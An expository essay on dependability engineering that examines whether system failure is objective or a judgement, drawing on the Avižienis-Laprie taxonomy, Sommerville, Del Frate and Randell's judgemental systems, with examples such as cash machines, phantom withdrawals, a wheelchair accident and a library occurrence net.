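# Objective and perceived failure: who decides that a system has failed

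## What failure means in dependability, and where the dispute lies

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Engineers apply the term to computers and to the larger systems of machines and people around them, and it covers several narrower qualities. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues list five: availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), integrity (absence of improper alterations) and maintainability (the ability to undergo repair and change). Where security matters, they add confidentiality, the absence of unauthorized disclosure. These qualities can conflict. For example, a machine that shuts down at the first sign of trouble may be very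 safe but rarely available.

Many dependability measures depend on counting failures. A reliability figure describes how long a system tends to run before it fails, and an availability figure depends on how long each failure lasts. Any doubt about what counts as a failure therefore makes these figures uncertain too. Some engineers treat a failure as a fact about the system, determined by its specification or its function. Others treat it as a judgement, on which the owner, the user and the person who suffers the consequences may disagree.

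### From fault to failure

A cash machine's service is its behaviour as its users receive it, through the screen, the keypad, the card slot and the notes. Its function is what someone intends it to do, which is roughly to pay customers their own money, up to a daily limit, and to pay nobody else. The specification is the written or agreed description of that function, and it can be wrong or incomplete. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

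Suppose the daily limit is £300, and the software keeps a running total for each card, which it should reset to zero at midnight. A programmer forgot to allow for a machine that is offline at midnight. That omission is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. Then one night the machine is offline, and a customer who withdrew £200 on Monday starts Tuesday with a total of £200 instead of zero. The wrong total is an error. If she asks for £50, the new total is £250, so the machine pays. She has received correct service, and the next midnight reset removes the error. If she instead asks for £150, the total would be £350, so the machine fails by refusing a withdrawal she is entitled to make.

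The chain can run on from there, because the failure of a component is a fault in whatever larger system contains it, in this case the bank's network. (The vocabulary of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, uses "fault" differently, for the inability to perform that a failure leaves behind.)

### Where perception and failure come apart

On another day the same customer, with nothing yet counted towards her limit, asks for £400. The limit is £300, so the machine refuses, as its specification requires. She walks away sure that it is broken. The screen was the same one she would have seen on the Tuesday when the machine really had failed, so she could not have told the two refusals apart.

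Now suppose that the machine pays out the right notes and prints a correct receipt, but also sends a copy of the card's data to a thief. No customer sees a failure, and nobody complains.

A detecting circuit can make two mistakes. Avižienis and colleagues call it a false alarm when the circuit signals a loss of function that has not occurred, and an unsignalled failure when it misses one that has. A customer also detects failures and can make the same two mistakes.

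An invented example shows how this affects a failure count. In one month the machine handles 10,000 requests. It correctly refuses 120 of them for exceeding the limit, and it leaks card data during 300 of the withdrawals that it pays. A count based on customers' complaints gives up to 120 failures. An engineer who knows about the leak counts 300, none of which are among the refused requests.

Studies built on customers' reports share this limit. For *Self-Service Technologies* (2000), Meuter, Ostrom and colleagues asked members of an online survey panel to describe in detail a memorable encounter with cash machines, telephone banking, hotel checkout kiosks or similar technology, and collected more than 800 incidents. The method is sensible for learning what satisfies and annoys customers. But a failure that nobody noticed cannot appear in such a collection, and customers can report a correct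 refusal as a bad experience.

### Failure by what standard?

*Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010), a French paper on industrial systems, observes that any study of failures has to begin by deciding where the normal ends and the abnormal begins, and that there may be several ways to draw that line for one system. Standards often leave the decision open. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required", without specifying who sets the requirements. There are three main candidates.

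The specification is the most straightforward standard for judging failure. A system fails when it departs from its specification, so two inspectors with the same document and the same log should count the same number of failures, whatever they think of the machine. The glossary of *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, an engineers' handbook, includes the note "Meaningless without performance spec" in its entry on failure.

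A specification can cover more than the end result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the terms fault, error and failure to programs in which a language model carries out long tasks by calling tools. Its specification consists of a goal, conditions that must hold along the way, a set of authorized actions and a budget. An agent can therefore reach its goal and still fail, and an unauthorized disclosure is a safety failure whatever the final answer. Likewise, the leaking cash machine has failed if its specification requires confidentiality.

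If a cash machine's specification never mentions card data, a leak of that data is not a failure by the specification, which is hard to accept. Avižienis and colleagues instead judge failure against the system's intended function. That standard is valuable because it catches mistakes in the specification as well as in the machine. A cash machine is meant to give customers access to their money without giving it to thieves, so the leak is a failure. But someone has to say what the intended function was, possibly after the event. The bank intends a daily limit, for example, though some of its customers would have wanted none if asked.

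Failure can also be judged by a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in how the system behaves. Sommerville argues in *System Dependability* (2011) that nobody can settle objectively whether a complex system has failed, and that the answer depends on the judgement of the user who experienced its behaviour. The best reason for this standard is that people can want incompatible things from one system, and judging failure against a single document or function hides the conflict. In his example, one group of staff needs a second group to enter information that the second group doesn't use in its own work. Whatever the designers specify, one of the groups will be unhappy. He also points out that users don't read specifications or care about them, and that no specification covers everything a complex system should and should not do.

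Sommerville limits the claim, though. He accepts that engineers can write a definitive specification for control systems and for highly proceduralized work such as air traffic management. His target is the large office system that serves many departments at once. A cash machine probably lies nearer to the control system, which makes it a rather favourable case for the specification, and even here the standards disagree. By the specification the £400 refusal is correct service. By the function it is correct too, provided that the limit belongs to the function. By the criterion of a customer who wants her cash when she needs it, the machine failed. (Whatever decides the matter, Randell (2008) calls it a "judgemental system".)

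### Three disagreements in the word "perceived"

When someone calls a failure "merely perceived", the dispute may be about the criterion for failure, the evidence or the severity. This division serves only to sort the cases that follow. It is not an established taxonomy, and real disputes often mix the three.

In a disagreement over the criterion, both sides agree on what the system did. The bank and the customer agree that she asked for £400, that the limit was £300 and that the machine refused. They disagree about whether such a refusal counts as a failure, and a complete video recording of the encounter would not settle that.

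In a disagreement over the evidence, both sides would apply the same criterion but disagree about what happened. Cash machines are a long-running example. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson describes British customers of the early 1990s who found debits on their accounts for withdrawals they had not made, the so-called phantom withdrawals. Banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have defrauded them. The banks did not need to argue that a stray debit was correct service, because they denied that their systems were ever at fault.

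The two sides interpreted the same data differently. English banks maintained that a computer security problem would scatter disputed withdrawals at random around the country. Most of the disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless cardholders. Anderson replied that most thefts by bank staff also show up at machines in the victim's neighbourhood.

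In June 1992 the British minister responsible for bank regulation claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. Under pressure from a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. The last rate amounts to about 88 errors a day, some 44 times the original figure, which had plainly been far too low. Anderson put the rate higher still, at 1 in 10,000, or 300 errors a day, partly because branch staff chased complainants away and partly because many people never notice a single wrong debit. His estimate deserves some caution, because he presented it as a best guess and was working as an expert for the customers who were suing.

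When the evidence is inconclusive, a rule about the burden of proof can decide who pays, but it does not establish what the machine did. In the United States the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer. According to Anderson, false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year. Disputes continued with chip cards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chip & PIN’s unpredictable numbers are predictable* reports that banks still answered such complaints by pointing to logs in which the customer's PIN appeared, while researchers had found a weakness in the cards' authentication that could explain some of the withdrawals.

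People can agree that a system failed and still disagree about how severe the failure was. If a cash machine stops working for ten minutes at three in the morning, the failure is trivial to the bank but serious to someone who needs the taxi fare home from a hospital. Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of the severity scale by comparing the harm a failure does with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure the two are roughly equal, and in a catastrophic failure the harm is orders of magnitude greater. They leave the levels in between, and how often each may acceptably occur, to be set for each application.

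Severity matters to the overall verdict because systems usually fail now and then, and people still call them dependable as long as the failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable can change greatly. The first requirements for AAS, a planned replacement for American air traffic control systems, allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as much. A system that went down for one minute a year would have missed the original target but met the later one.

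### Interests, beliefs and people who never touch the machine

A definition of failure can depend on stakeholders without depending on what they believe. It could count a behaviour as a failure for a stakeholder when it damages her interests. If a system leaks a customer's card data, the leak damages her interest in keeping her money, whether or not she ever hears of it. The same leak benefits the thief, so under this definition it is a failure for the customer but not for the thief.

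Definitions that do rest on belief have odd consequences. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) quotes another definition of Sommerville's, in which dependability is "The extent to which a critical system is trusted by its users". The book concludes that engineers would then need only to make users believe that services are free of failure, whether or not they are. By that measure the leaking cash machine is highly dependable until the newspapers find out. Sommerville's claim that failure is the user's judgement has a similar problem if taken literally, because he lists the user's knowledge among the things that shape the judgement, and a user who doesn't know about the leak cannot judge it to be a failure.

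The refused withdrawal also shows how a customer's interests can differ from her beliefs. She believes that the machine has let her down, but the £300 limit also caps what a thief could take in a day with her stolen card, so it may serve her interests on balance. It may not if she urgently needed the £400 that evening. Someone still has to decide what her interests are and how to weigh them, and people will disagree about that too. But under an interest-based definition, a failure still counts as a failure when the person it harms doesn't know about it.

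European product law works in a similar way, though only for safety. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What a person is entitled to expect may differ from what they actually expect. The directive's preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024) calls for an "objective analysis" of the safety that the public at large may expect, and sets aside the expectations of any particular person. A manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Although a defect is a property of a product and not an event, as a failure is, the directive shows that a standard can be based on what people are entitled to expect without surveying their opinions.

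The directive also gives a right to compensation to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product, whether or not that person used it. Users receive a system's service, while affected parties are non-users whom its behaviour affects. Suppose the customer at the leaking machine shares her account with her husband, who never uses cash machines, and the thief empties the account. The husband did not see the machine's screen or help write its specification. A count of user-reported failures would miss him because he is not a user and has nothing to report until the bank statement arrives.

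## The standard dependability taxonomy

Most of the vocabulary in the cash machine example comes from a taxonomy that began in 1980, when two groups on fault-tolerant computing set up a joint committee to agree on concepts and terms. The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie produced a synthesis in 1985, and a book with text in five languages followed in 1992. Engineers now treat a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues as the standard version. They describe it as an attempt to record a minimum consensus on concepts, and they say that there is not yet a consensus on how to measure dependability.

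### From the specification to the function

Laprie's 1985 synthesis defined failure as "the delivery of a service not complying with the specified service". *Failure* (Del Frate, 2014), a doctoral thesis on how engineers use the concept, reprints this definition and more than fifty others. Under one of these, from a 1981 United States military standard, an item fails when it does not, or would not, "perform as previously specified". In both definitions, the specification determines whether something has failed.

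Del Frate retells a wheelchair accident that shows a problem with judging failure by the specification. An electric wheelchair started moving by itself, drove off a subway platform and badly injured the person in it. Investigators found that an electromagnetic field at 1.89 GHz, a frequency used by digital telephone networks, had set it off. The manufacturer denied responsibility because the chair met its specification, which required insulation only against fields of up to 1 GHz. If the specification decides what counts as a failure, the manufacturer was right and the chair had not failed. The court disagreed, holding that the specification for a wheelchair meant for public places should have allowed for telephone networks.

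The chair did fail under the 2004 taxonomy. Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as service that implements the system's function. Service can fall short of this because it departs from the specification or because the specification did not describe the function adequately. They call an inadequacy in the specification a specification fault. It may be an omission or an error, such as a misinterpretation, an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake. The 1 GHz limit looks like an unwarranted assumption about where people use their wheelchairs.

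The change also made the chain from fault to failure more coherent. If failure means departure from the specification, a system that follows a mistaken specification never fails, and the mistake is hard to call a fault because it causes no failures. When the function is the standard, a mistake in the specification counts as a fault, and engineers have a reason to look for it. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a workshop paper by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell that predates the 2004 version, uses the term validation for checking the specification itself and notes that specification faults can come to light at any stage of development. The change affects reliability figures too, since a fleet of wheelchairs that lurched forward near every telephone mast could have a terrible record by its function despite a perfect one by its specification.

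The drawback is that someone has to say what the system was intended to do, as with the cash machine's daily limit. This hardly matters for the wheelchair, because nobody intends a telephone network to steer one. But after an accident, people may be tempted to describe the function so broadly that any bad outcome counts as a failure. "To carry a person" and "to carry a person safely anywhere the public goes" are both reasonable descriptions of a wheelchair's function, but the manufacturer would much prefer to be judged by the first.

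### What users perceive

The 2004 paper defines a system's service as its behaviour "as it is perceived by its user(s)". A failure is a departure of the delivered service from correct service, so the definition of failure seems to depend on perception. If two users perceive a system differently, it may have failed for one and not the other.

The surrounding definitions don't support that reading. Avižienis and colleagues define a user as another system that receives the service, which may be a person, a program or a piece of hardware. A system's external state is the part of its state that users can perceive at the interface, and the delivered service is a sequence of external states. Perceiving a service, in this sense, means receiving it. A printer that receives a garbled file from a server has perceived incorrect service, even though it makes no judgment about the service.

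The verb "perceive" appears again in the classification of failures by consistency, which applies when a system has two or more users. A failure is consistent if all users perceive the incorrect service identically, and inconsistent if they perceive it differently, in which case some may perceive correct service. Engineers usually call inconsistent failures Byzantine. For example, suppose a train leaves from platform 4 of a station that has one departure board in the hall and another on the footbridge. If both boards show platform 6, the failure is consistent. If the hall board shows 6 and the footbridge board shows 4, the failure is inconsistent, and the passengers on the footbridge have received correct service.

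Suppose instead that both boards correctly show platform 4, in small letters. One passenger reads the number and catches her train. Another has poor eyesight, misses his, and says that the boards are useless. He may have a good case, but this is not an inconsistent failure, because both passengers received the same service and the difference was in their eyesight. The £400 refusal at the cash machine is similar, because the bank and the customer agreed that it happened but disagreed about whether it was a failure. The 2004 taxonomy has a category for users who receive different service, but none for users who receive the same service and judge it by different criteria.

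The earlier drafts mostly support this. In the workshop paper, Avižienis and colleagues grouped consistent and inconsistent failures under the label "perception by several users", which sounds like a matter of opinion. By 2004 the label was "consistency". But even in the workshop paper they applied the same distinction to errors inside a system, where the output goes to two or more components, and components don't have criteria of their own. The word "perceive" was still used in 2004 and is rather misleading, since "receive" would have worked just as well in the definitions.

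### Four ways to describe a failure

Consistency is one of four viewpoints from which Avižienis and colleagues describe a failure. Another is the failure domain, or what went wrong with the service. A departure board that shows the wrong platform has a content failure. If it shows the right platform after the train has left, it has a timing failure. A timing failure can also be early, as when the board drops a train still at the platform. When both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. A board frozen on last night's trains has halted, and one that flickers through random letters is erratic. A blank board is an example of what they call silence, a special case of halting.

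Detectability concerns whether the system warns its users of a failure. A frozen board with an "out of order" message has a signalled failure, and a frozen board without one has an unsignalled failure. In this part of the taxonomy, failure is objective, because whether the service has failed is a separate fact from whether the system has reported a failure. Without that separation, a warning could not be a false alarm and a failure could not go unsignalled.

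The consequences of a failure determine its severity, and engineers choose the scale to suit the quality at stake. For availability, they might grade failures by the length of the outage, and for confidentiality, by the type of information disclosed. Severity also depends on harm to people who never use the system, because the relevant consequences are those for its environment, meaning the people, machines and physical surroundings it interacts with. Such harm affects only how a service failure is graded and does not make an otherwise correct service a failure.

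The comparison of harm with benefit that defines the two ends of the scale also ignores who is harmed and who benefits. For example, a crop-spraying drone might save a farmer £200 on every flight, then one day drift off course and do £200 of damage to a neighbour's vegetables. The harm is about equal to the benefit of a correct flight, so the failure counts as minor. The farmer might accept that, but the neighbour has suffered the damage without benefiting from any of the flights.

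### Failures that are "subjective and disputable"

Straight after explaining specification faults, Avižienis and colleagues write that failures "can be subjective and disputable". They explain that it may take judgement to identify and characterize a failure. This is a weaker claim than Sommerville's view that nobody can settle objectively whether a complex system has failed, although the two sound similar when the phrase is quoted alone. The sentence before the quoted phrase describes an undesired event that people may recognize only afterwards, perhaps through its consequences, and adds in brackets that the event "is in fact a failure". So people who later judge the event to be a failure are finding out something that was already true.

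I think this is the right reading, at least where the function is clear. The wheelchair had failed when it rolled towards the edge of the platform, whatever its specification required and however long the court took to decide. But if the parties never agreed on a function, a judge who rules on what the system was for is partly making a choice, and it is hard to see what fact about failure existed before the ruling. Avižienis and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of judgement in their discussion of failure, although they lead to very different disputes. More records and better investigators can help discover a settled function, but they won't reconcile people who wanted different things.

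The taxonomy depends more openly on viewpoint in its definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which implies that someone does the adjudging. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell explain why in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a longer research report with the same title as the workshop paper. Any cause has causes of its own, and an investigator could keep asking why programmers make mistakes or why integrated circuits fail. Calling something a fault is a way to stop, and the stopping point depends on who is asking: a repair shop might name a faulty circuit board, while a semiconductor physicist might name a flaw in one crystal on it. The 2004 paper goes further with faults that arise from incompetence. When a mistake has cost lives or money, a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether it was professional malpractice. Randell later argued that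 failures need judges as well.

### Acceptable to whom?

A system that sometimes fails can still be dependable. In *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell judge dependability by whether failures stay within acceptable limits of frequency and severity. The 2004 paper calls a breach of those limits a dependability failure, to distinguish it from individual service failures, and the longer research report calls it a "meta-failure".

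Suppose a system has ten outages of 20 seconds each in a year, or 200 seconds in all. Each outage is a service failure. The same outages also amount to a dependability failure if the system's requirements allow only three seconds of outage a year, but not if they allow five minutes.

Both limits come from AAS, the planned American air traffic control system. Avižienis and colleagues cite the original three-second limit as an example of a fault in the requirements, because an unjustifiably high requirement raises costs and can make a project fail. They estimate that $1.5 billion was wasted on AAS. On this account, the five-minute limit corrected a mistake. An air traveller could say the same change lowered the standard, and nobody could tell from a log of outages which description is right.

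In the earlier, longer research report, Avižienis and colleagues wrote that a dependable system avoids failures more frequent or more severe, and outages longer, than is acceptable "to the user(s)". The 2004 definition drops those three words and no longer specifies who must find the failures acceptable. This is better in one respect, because it leaves room for a regulator or a neighbour to find them unacceptable. Under the older wording, a factory control system that satisfied the staff but regularly polluted the river would have been dependable, because the people downstream aren't its users. But the newer wording doesn't give the regulator or the neighbour a right to decide, so two reviewers can agree on every service failure in the log and still disagree on whether the system is dependable.

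The 2004 paper offers a partial answer, a dependability and security specification that the parties agree on in advance. It states the goals for each quality, the kinds of faults to expect and the conditions in which the system will run. The specification is very useful to anyone who took part in the agreement but doesn't help much with a complaint from someone else.

### What the standards require

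In 1990 the IEC's standard vocabulary defined failure as "the termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function". The newer definition, loss of ability to perform "as required", drops the word "function", so it can cover requirements that are awkward to describe as functions. A 1990 glossary from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, is close to the older IEC definition but adds that the item must perform its required functions within specified performance requirements.

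The IEC and the IEEE use "failure" and "fault" differently, however. For the IEC, a failure is an event, and a fault is the state that follows it. The IEEE glossary uses "failure" for the inability to perform a required function and "fault" for a defect, such as a broken wire. As Del Frate points out, what the IEC calls a fault is more or less what the IEEE calls a failure, and even a 2006 IEC standard on reliability analysis explicitly uses the two terms interchangeably, for historical reasons.

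The IEC also defines failure as a loss of ability, while the dependability taxonomy defines it by the service that users receive. Del Frate's example is a light switch in a rarely visited attic, which slowly corrodes until it can no longer pass a current. By the IEC's definition, the switch fails at that moment. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the corrosion is a dormant fault, and the failure occurs only when someone presses the switch and the light doesn't come on. If that happens three years later, the failure dates under the two definitions differ by three years, which matters when estimating how long such switches last.

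The 1990 IEC vocabulary defines a required function as one considered necessary to provide a given service, and a service as a set of functions that an organization offers to a user. It does not define "function". Del Frate notes that the definitions are circular, and none of them specifies whose requirements count.

Even when a system's function is obvious, people must still decide what counts as failure. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant stops the flow of a fluid. If it closes too fast, it can cause a dangerous pressure shock, and if it closes too slowly, it is useless. Two reliability engineers cited by Del Frate give a typical target of 10 seconds, with an acceptable deviation of 4 seconds either way. A valve that closes in 5 seconds has therefore failed, even though it stops the flow. There are good physical reasons to set limits at both ends, but someone still had to choose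 the 4-second deviation.

Engineering writers disagree about who decides that a product has failed. Chillarege, writing about software in 1996, held that a product fails when it disappoints the customer's expectations or when the customer can't do useful work with it. Yellman replied that engineers will call a product a failure if it demonstrably performs below its specification, whether or not customers think it met their expectations. This is a strong objection, because under Chillarege's definition a product could stop failing when its customers learned to expect less. Contrary to Chillarege's view, a 1982 text on structural safety defines failure as whatever the structural engineer defines it to be "and nothing else".

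### Three notions of failure

Del Frate's thesis includes a survey, written with two colleagues, of thirty engineering definitions of failure. They tested whether each definition excluded non-failures, included all failures, applied to processes as well as objects, and was clear enough for a mixed team to use. No definition passed all four tests, and six passed three. They did the scoring themselves and marked each test only yes or no, so the exact numbers mean little, but the definitions do vary.

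Del Frate later grouped the most influential definitions of failure under three notions. Under the function-based notion, which the IEC uses, an item fails when it can no longer perform its function. Under the specification-based notion, it fails when it departs from its specification. Under the material-based notion, it fails when its physical condition deteriorates, for example by cracking or corroding. He argues that the three are independent, so an event can be a failure under one and not the others.

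Engineers have disagreed in this way. One investigator described a steel trailer tank used to haul chemicals. Bacteria had badly corroded its inner surface, but it had not leaked. He treated it as a clear case of failure. Other engineers who later discussed the case concluded that the tank was functioning properly because it still held fluid. Both sides accepted the facts but disagreed about the criterion for failure, and all of them were specialists, with no customers involved.

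The pins that attach a jet engine to an aircraft's wing are an example of the reverse. Their designers want them to break under an abnormal load, such as in a very hard landing, so that the engine comes away cleanly. A pin that snaps under such a load has failed materially but done its job. A pin that snaps in ordinary flight has failed on both counts, as happened in 1992, when metal fatigue broke the pins of one engine on a cargo Boeing 747 climbing away from Amsterdam in good weather. The engine tore loose, damaged the wing and knocked off the engine next to it, and the aircraft crashed into a suburb of the city.

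Del Frate discusses a 1999 investigation into failures of car seat belts. It describes the push-buttons that release the belts as failed and yet still functioning, without explaining how a button can be both. This is a contradiction if there is only one notion of failure, but it may make sense if we distinguish three.

Suppose the plastic of a button has cracked, but pressing it still releases the belt. The button has failed on the material-based notion but not on the function-based one, because it still does what a button is for. On the specification-based notion, the verdict depends on what the specification requires. If it requires the plastic to stay intact for ten years and the crack appears in the fourth, the button has failed. If it covers only the force needed to release the belt, the button has not failed. So "failed yet functioning" could just mean that the button has failed as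 a piece of plastic but still functions as a button.

The number of failures also depends on which notion of failure is used. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 belts, 50 have cracked buttons, and in 5 of those a chip of plastic has fallen into the buckle and jammed it. An engineer who counts material failures reports 50, while one who counts belts that no longer work reports 5. Although the count of 5 matters to a driver today, the count of 50 is a better warning of what may happen next year. A manufacturer that recorded only the 5 would have less reason to recall the other 45 cars.

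### From one customer to many stakeholders

All three notions apply to an individual item, usually one already in use. Del Frate thinks this is too narrow, and he traces the function-based notion to an older way of designing products, in which one department after another works towards the needs of a single customer, the end user. Even then, the customer and the user were not always the same. In the early 1920s, General Electric had to choose between air cooling and water cooling for its household refrigerator's compressor. The air-cooled version would use about $1.30 more electricity every six months. General Electric's most important customers were the electricity companies, so it chose air cooling.

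Many firms now design with mixed teams that also consider the people who make, repair and dispose of a product. For this setting, Del Frate and his colleagues define failure by the design team's goals. An object, process or service that the team has developed fails if it cannot meet those goals. This definition includes cases that are hard to fit into the older one. Metal bearings that crack in the factory have failed, even though no user received them. A computer casing designed for full recycling can fail after its useful life, because recyclers commonly throw away plastic parts that weigh 25 grams or less.

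A type of product can also fail while most examples of it work. In the early 1980s Ford introduced an ignition module with the goal that garages would return no more than 1.6 of every 100 installed. Returns were so far above this that Ford issued a recall. Engineers had underestimated the heat in the engine compartment, but many modules in cooler regions worked. For 10,000 cars, the goal would have allowed 160 returns. If 500 modules had come back, the type would have failed even though 9,500 drivers had no failure to report. This resembles a dependability failure in the 2004 taxonomy, except that the threshold is the design team's goal.

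The new definition specifies that the design team's standard applies, and Del Frate says explicitly that this is meant to keep outsiders from adding their own goals. Manufacturing engineers, repairers and suppliers can join the team, and their needs can become goals. The needs of people outside the team count only if someone on it considers them. A team can also reduce its failures by setting lower goals, much as a product has fewer failures under Chillarege's definition when customers expect less of it.

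By Del Frate's definition, the Ford Explorer was not a product failure, an uncomfortable result that he accepts. In the early 1990s Ford made nearly $8,000 on each large sport utility vehicle such as the Explorer, and less than $1,000 on an average saloon car. The weight and stiffness of these vehicles made severe injuries and deaths more likely in collisions, but compatibility with other vehicles in a crash was not one of the design team's goals. As late as 1997, a Ford engineering director conceded that it had not been an active part of the design. Del Frate allows that there may be compelling reasons to call such vehicles dangerous. But if an Explorer hits a smaller car, the injuries of that car's driver do not count as a failure of the Explorer, because she is neither a customer nor a member of the design team.

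## Randell's proposal that every failure has a judge

Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University and a co-author of the 2004 taxonomy, argues that any failure involves three systems. The first is the system that may have failed, such as a cash machine. The second is its environment, the wider system it interacts with, which here includes the bank's network and the customers. The third is the judgemental system, or judge for short, which decides whether the machine's behaviour was a failure.

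In the conference slides *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures* (2008), Randell accepts that a specification may imply what counts as correct service, provided that it exists and is complete, accurate and agreed. But he thinks the specification is often part of the problem. People may also be unsure where a complex system's boundaries lie, and they can't normally list all its possible failures in advance. He therefore proposes that every failure has a judge.

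Randell adds one word to the 2004 definition of failure by requiring that the service be "adjudged" to have deviated. The taxonomy had used that word only for faults. He also says that a dependable system's failures are not unacceptably frequent or severe "from some given viewpoint", so anyone who calls a system dependable must at least say whose viewpoint they are using.

### Who can be a judge

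Randell deliberately defines "judge" broadly. A judge can be a circuit that detects failures while the system runs, a person who holds a copy of the specification, or a court of enquiry that meets long afterwards. British courts had to judge a computer system in the disputes over the Post Office's Horizon accounts. *Program Specification* (Morgan, 2020) quotes a message from a system safety mailing list in which Randell added that the environment is sometimes also the judge. A customer who asks a cash machine for £400 and walks away sure that it is broken is both the machine's environment and its judge.

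A judge does not have to be a stakeholder. A detector circuit has no stake in the outcome, and a court is supposed to have none. A judge does not have to be a user either, and on this point Randell differs from Sommerville. The husband whose joint account the thief emptied never used the cash machine, but he can judge that it failed.

In an earlier set of slides, *Facing Up to Faults* (Randell, 2004), a system has failed if some other system judges that it has failed, "or could in principle have made" that judgement. The machine that secretly leaks card data has therefore failed even if nobody ever finds out, because an engineer who knew about the leak could have judged it a failure.

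But the phrase covers too much unless something limits which possible judges count. A thief could judge that a cash machine failed because it refused his stolen card. If any conceivable judge will do, almost everything a machine does is a failure. The 2008 slides avoid this by treating each verdict as true only from the judge's own viewpoint. The refusal is then a failure for the thief and correct service for the bank, without contradiction. The drawback is that "the machine failed", like "the shop is on the left", is incomplete unless we know whose viewpoint is meant.

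### A notation for what happened

Randell wanted a formal way to record the events that a judge considers. He and Koutny introduced one in a conference paper, *Failures* (Randell and Koutny, 2007), and developed it in a journal article (Koutny and Randell, 2009) that followed a 2008 report. Their method builds on the occurrence net, an older kind of diagram that records a single run of a system and shows which events depended on which.

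An invented example illustrates the proposal. One night, a reader drops an overdue book through a library's return slot. The same night, the library's computer charges a £2 fine on the loan. In the morning, a scanner reads the book and the computer closes the loan, but the fine stays on the account.

An occurrence net is a triple (C, E, F). C is a set of conditions, which are states that hold for a while. E is a set of events, which end some conditions and begin others. F, the flow relation, is the set of arrows that connect them. The library has six conditions:

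| | At first | In between | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | b1: with the reader | b2: in the bin | b3: recorded as returned |
| Account | a1: loan open, nothing owed | a2: loan open, £2 owed | a3: loan closed, £2 owed |

The three events are *return*, *fine* and *close*. The arrows run b1 → *return* → b2 for the book and a1 → *fine* → a2 for the account. Both b2 and a2 lead into *close*, which leads to b3 and a3. F contains these eight arrows as pairs, such as (b1, *return*) and (*return*, b2).

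Arrows may only connect a condition to an event or an event to a condition, and they may never form a loop. Every event needs at least one condition before it and one after it. A condition can have at most one arrow coming in and one going out, because in a single history each state began and ended in only one way.

One item causally precedes another if a path of arrows leads from it to the other. *Return* and *fine* both precede *close*. No path joins *return* to *fine* in either direction, so they are unordered in the net. Engineers call them concurrent, meaning that neither depended on the other, not that they happened at the same moment. The book may have gone into the bin before or after the computer charged the fine.

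A cut is a possible snapshot of the whole system. It is a set of conditions in which none precedes another, and to which no further condition can be added without breaking that rule. The library has five cuts: {b1, a1}, {b2, a1}, {b1, a2}, {b2, a2} and {b3, a3}. In {b2, a1}, the book is in the bin and the reader owes nothing. In {b1, a2}, she already owes £2 and still has the book. At most one of these two states can have occurred on the real night, and the net does not show which, if either, did.

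A structured occurrence net is a set of occurrence nets with formal relations between them. For example, an engineer could draw separate nets for the scanner and the accounts computer. *Close* would become two events, one in which the scanner reports the book and one in which the computer closes the loan, with a dashed arrow from one net to the other. A dashed line without an arrowhead would mean that the two events happened together. Another relation connects a net of a system's successive versions to a more detailed net of how each version behaved, so an investigator can tell whether something happened before or after a software update. The investigator can also use these relations to follow a chain of faults, errors and failures from one system into another.

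### One returned book, two verdicts

A judge rarely has the whole history. Randell represents the judge's evidence as another net, linked to the net of what happened by two relations, "retains" and "discards". The evidence can lack conditions and events. It can also lack arrows, in which case the judge knows that two things happened but not that one led to the other.

Suppose the reader and the librarian both judge the library's system by the same criterion, that it has failed if a reader has returned a book and the loan is still open. The reader remembers dropping the book through the slot, and she has an email, sent before the scanner ran, that shows an open loan and a £2 fine. Her evidence retains *return*, *fine* and the conditions b1, b2, a1 and a2, and discards *close*, b3 and a3. It stops at the cut {b2, a2}, where the book is in the bin and the loan is open, so she concludes that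 the system has failed. The librarian has the full log, which ends at {b3, a3} with the loan closed, and concludes that it has not.

Everything in the reader's evidence is true. The system did pass through {b2, a2}, and her mistake was to assume that nothing came after it. A more cautious judge with the same email would have said that she couldn't tell yet. So judges also need a rule for handling gaps in the evidence, and two judges with the same criterion and the same incomplete record can still disagree if one treats the record as complete. In the disputes over phantom withdrawals, the burden of proof served as such a rule.

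If the reader is given the full log too, she accepts that the loan is closed, but says that the system has failed if someone who has returned a book still owes money on it. Her criterion makes {b3, a3} a failure, because she owes £2, but the original criterion does not. The librarian may answer that the book was overdue and the reader deserved the fine, but then they are arguing about what a library should charge for.

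Some criteria cannot be applied from causal order alone. If the library's rules forbid it to fine anyone whose book is already in the bin, the verdict depends on whether *return* came before *fine*, which this net does not show. *Time in Structured Occurrence Nets* (Bhattacharyya, Li and Randell, 2016) extends the notation to events whose times are uncertain or missing. Suppose the computer charged the fine at midnight. If the reader is known to have returned the book between 11 and 11.30, the fine broke the rule. If she is known only to have returned it between 11.30 and 12.30, the judge still cannot tell whether it did.

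The triple (C, E, F) records what happened and what depended on what, but it doesn't mark any event as a failure or include the criterion for judging one. The notation can therefore show exactly how two judges' evidence differs, but if they have the same evidence and different criteria, their nets are identical.

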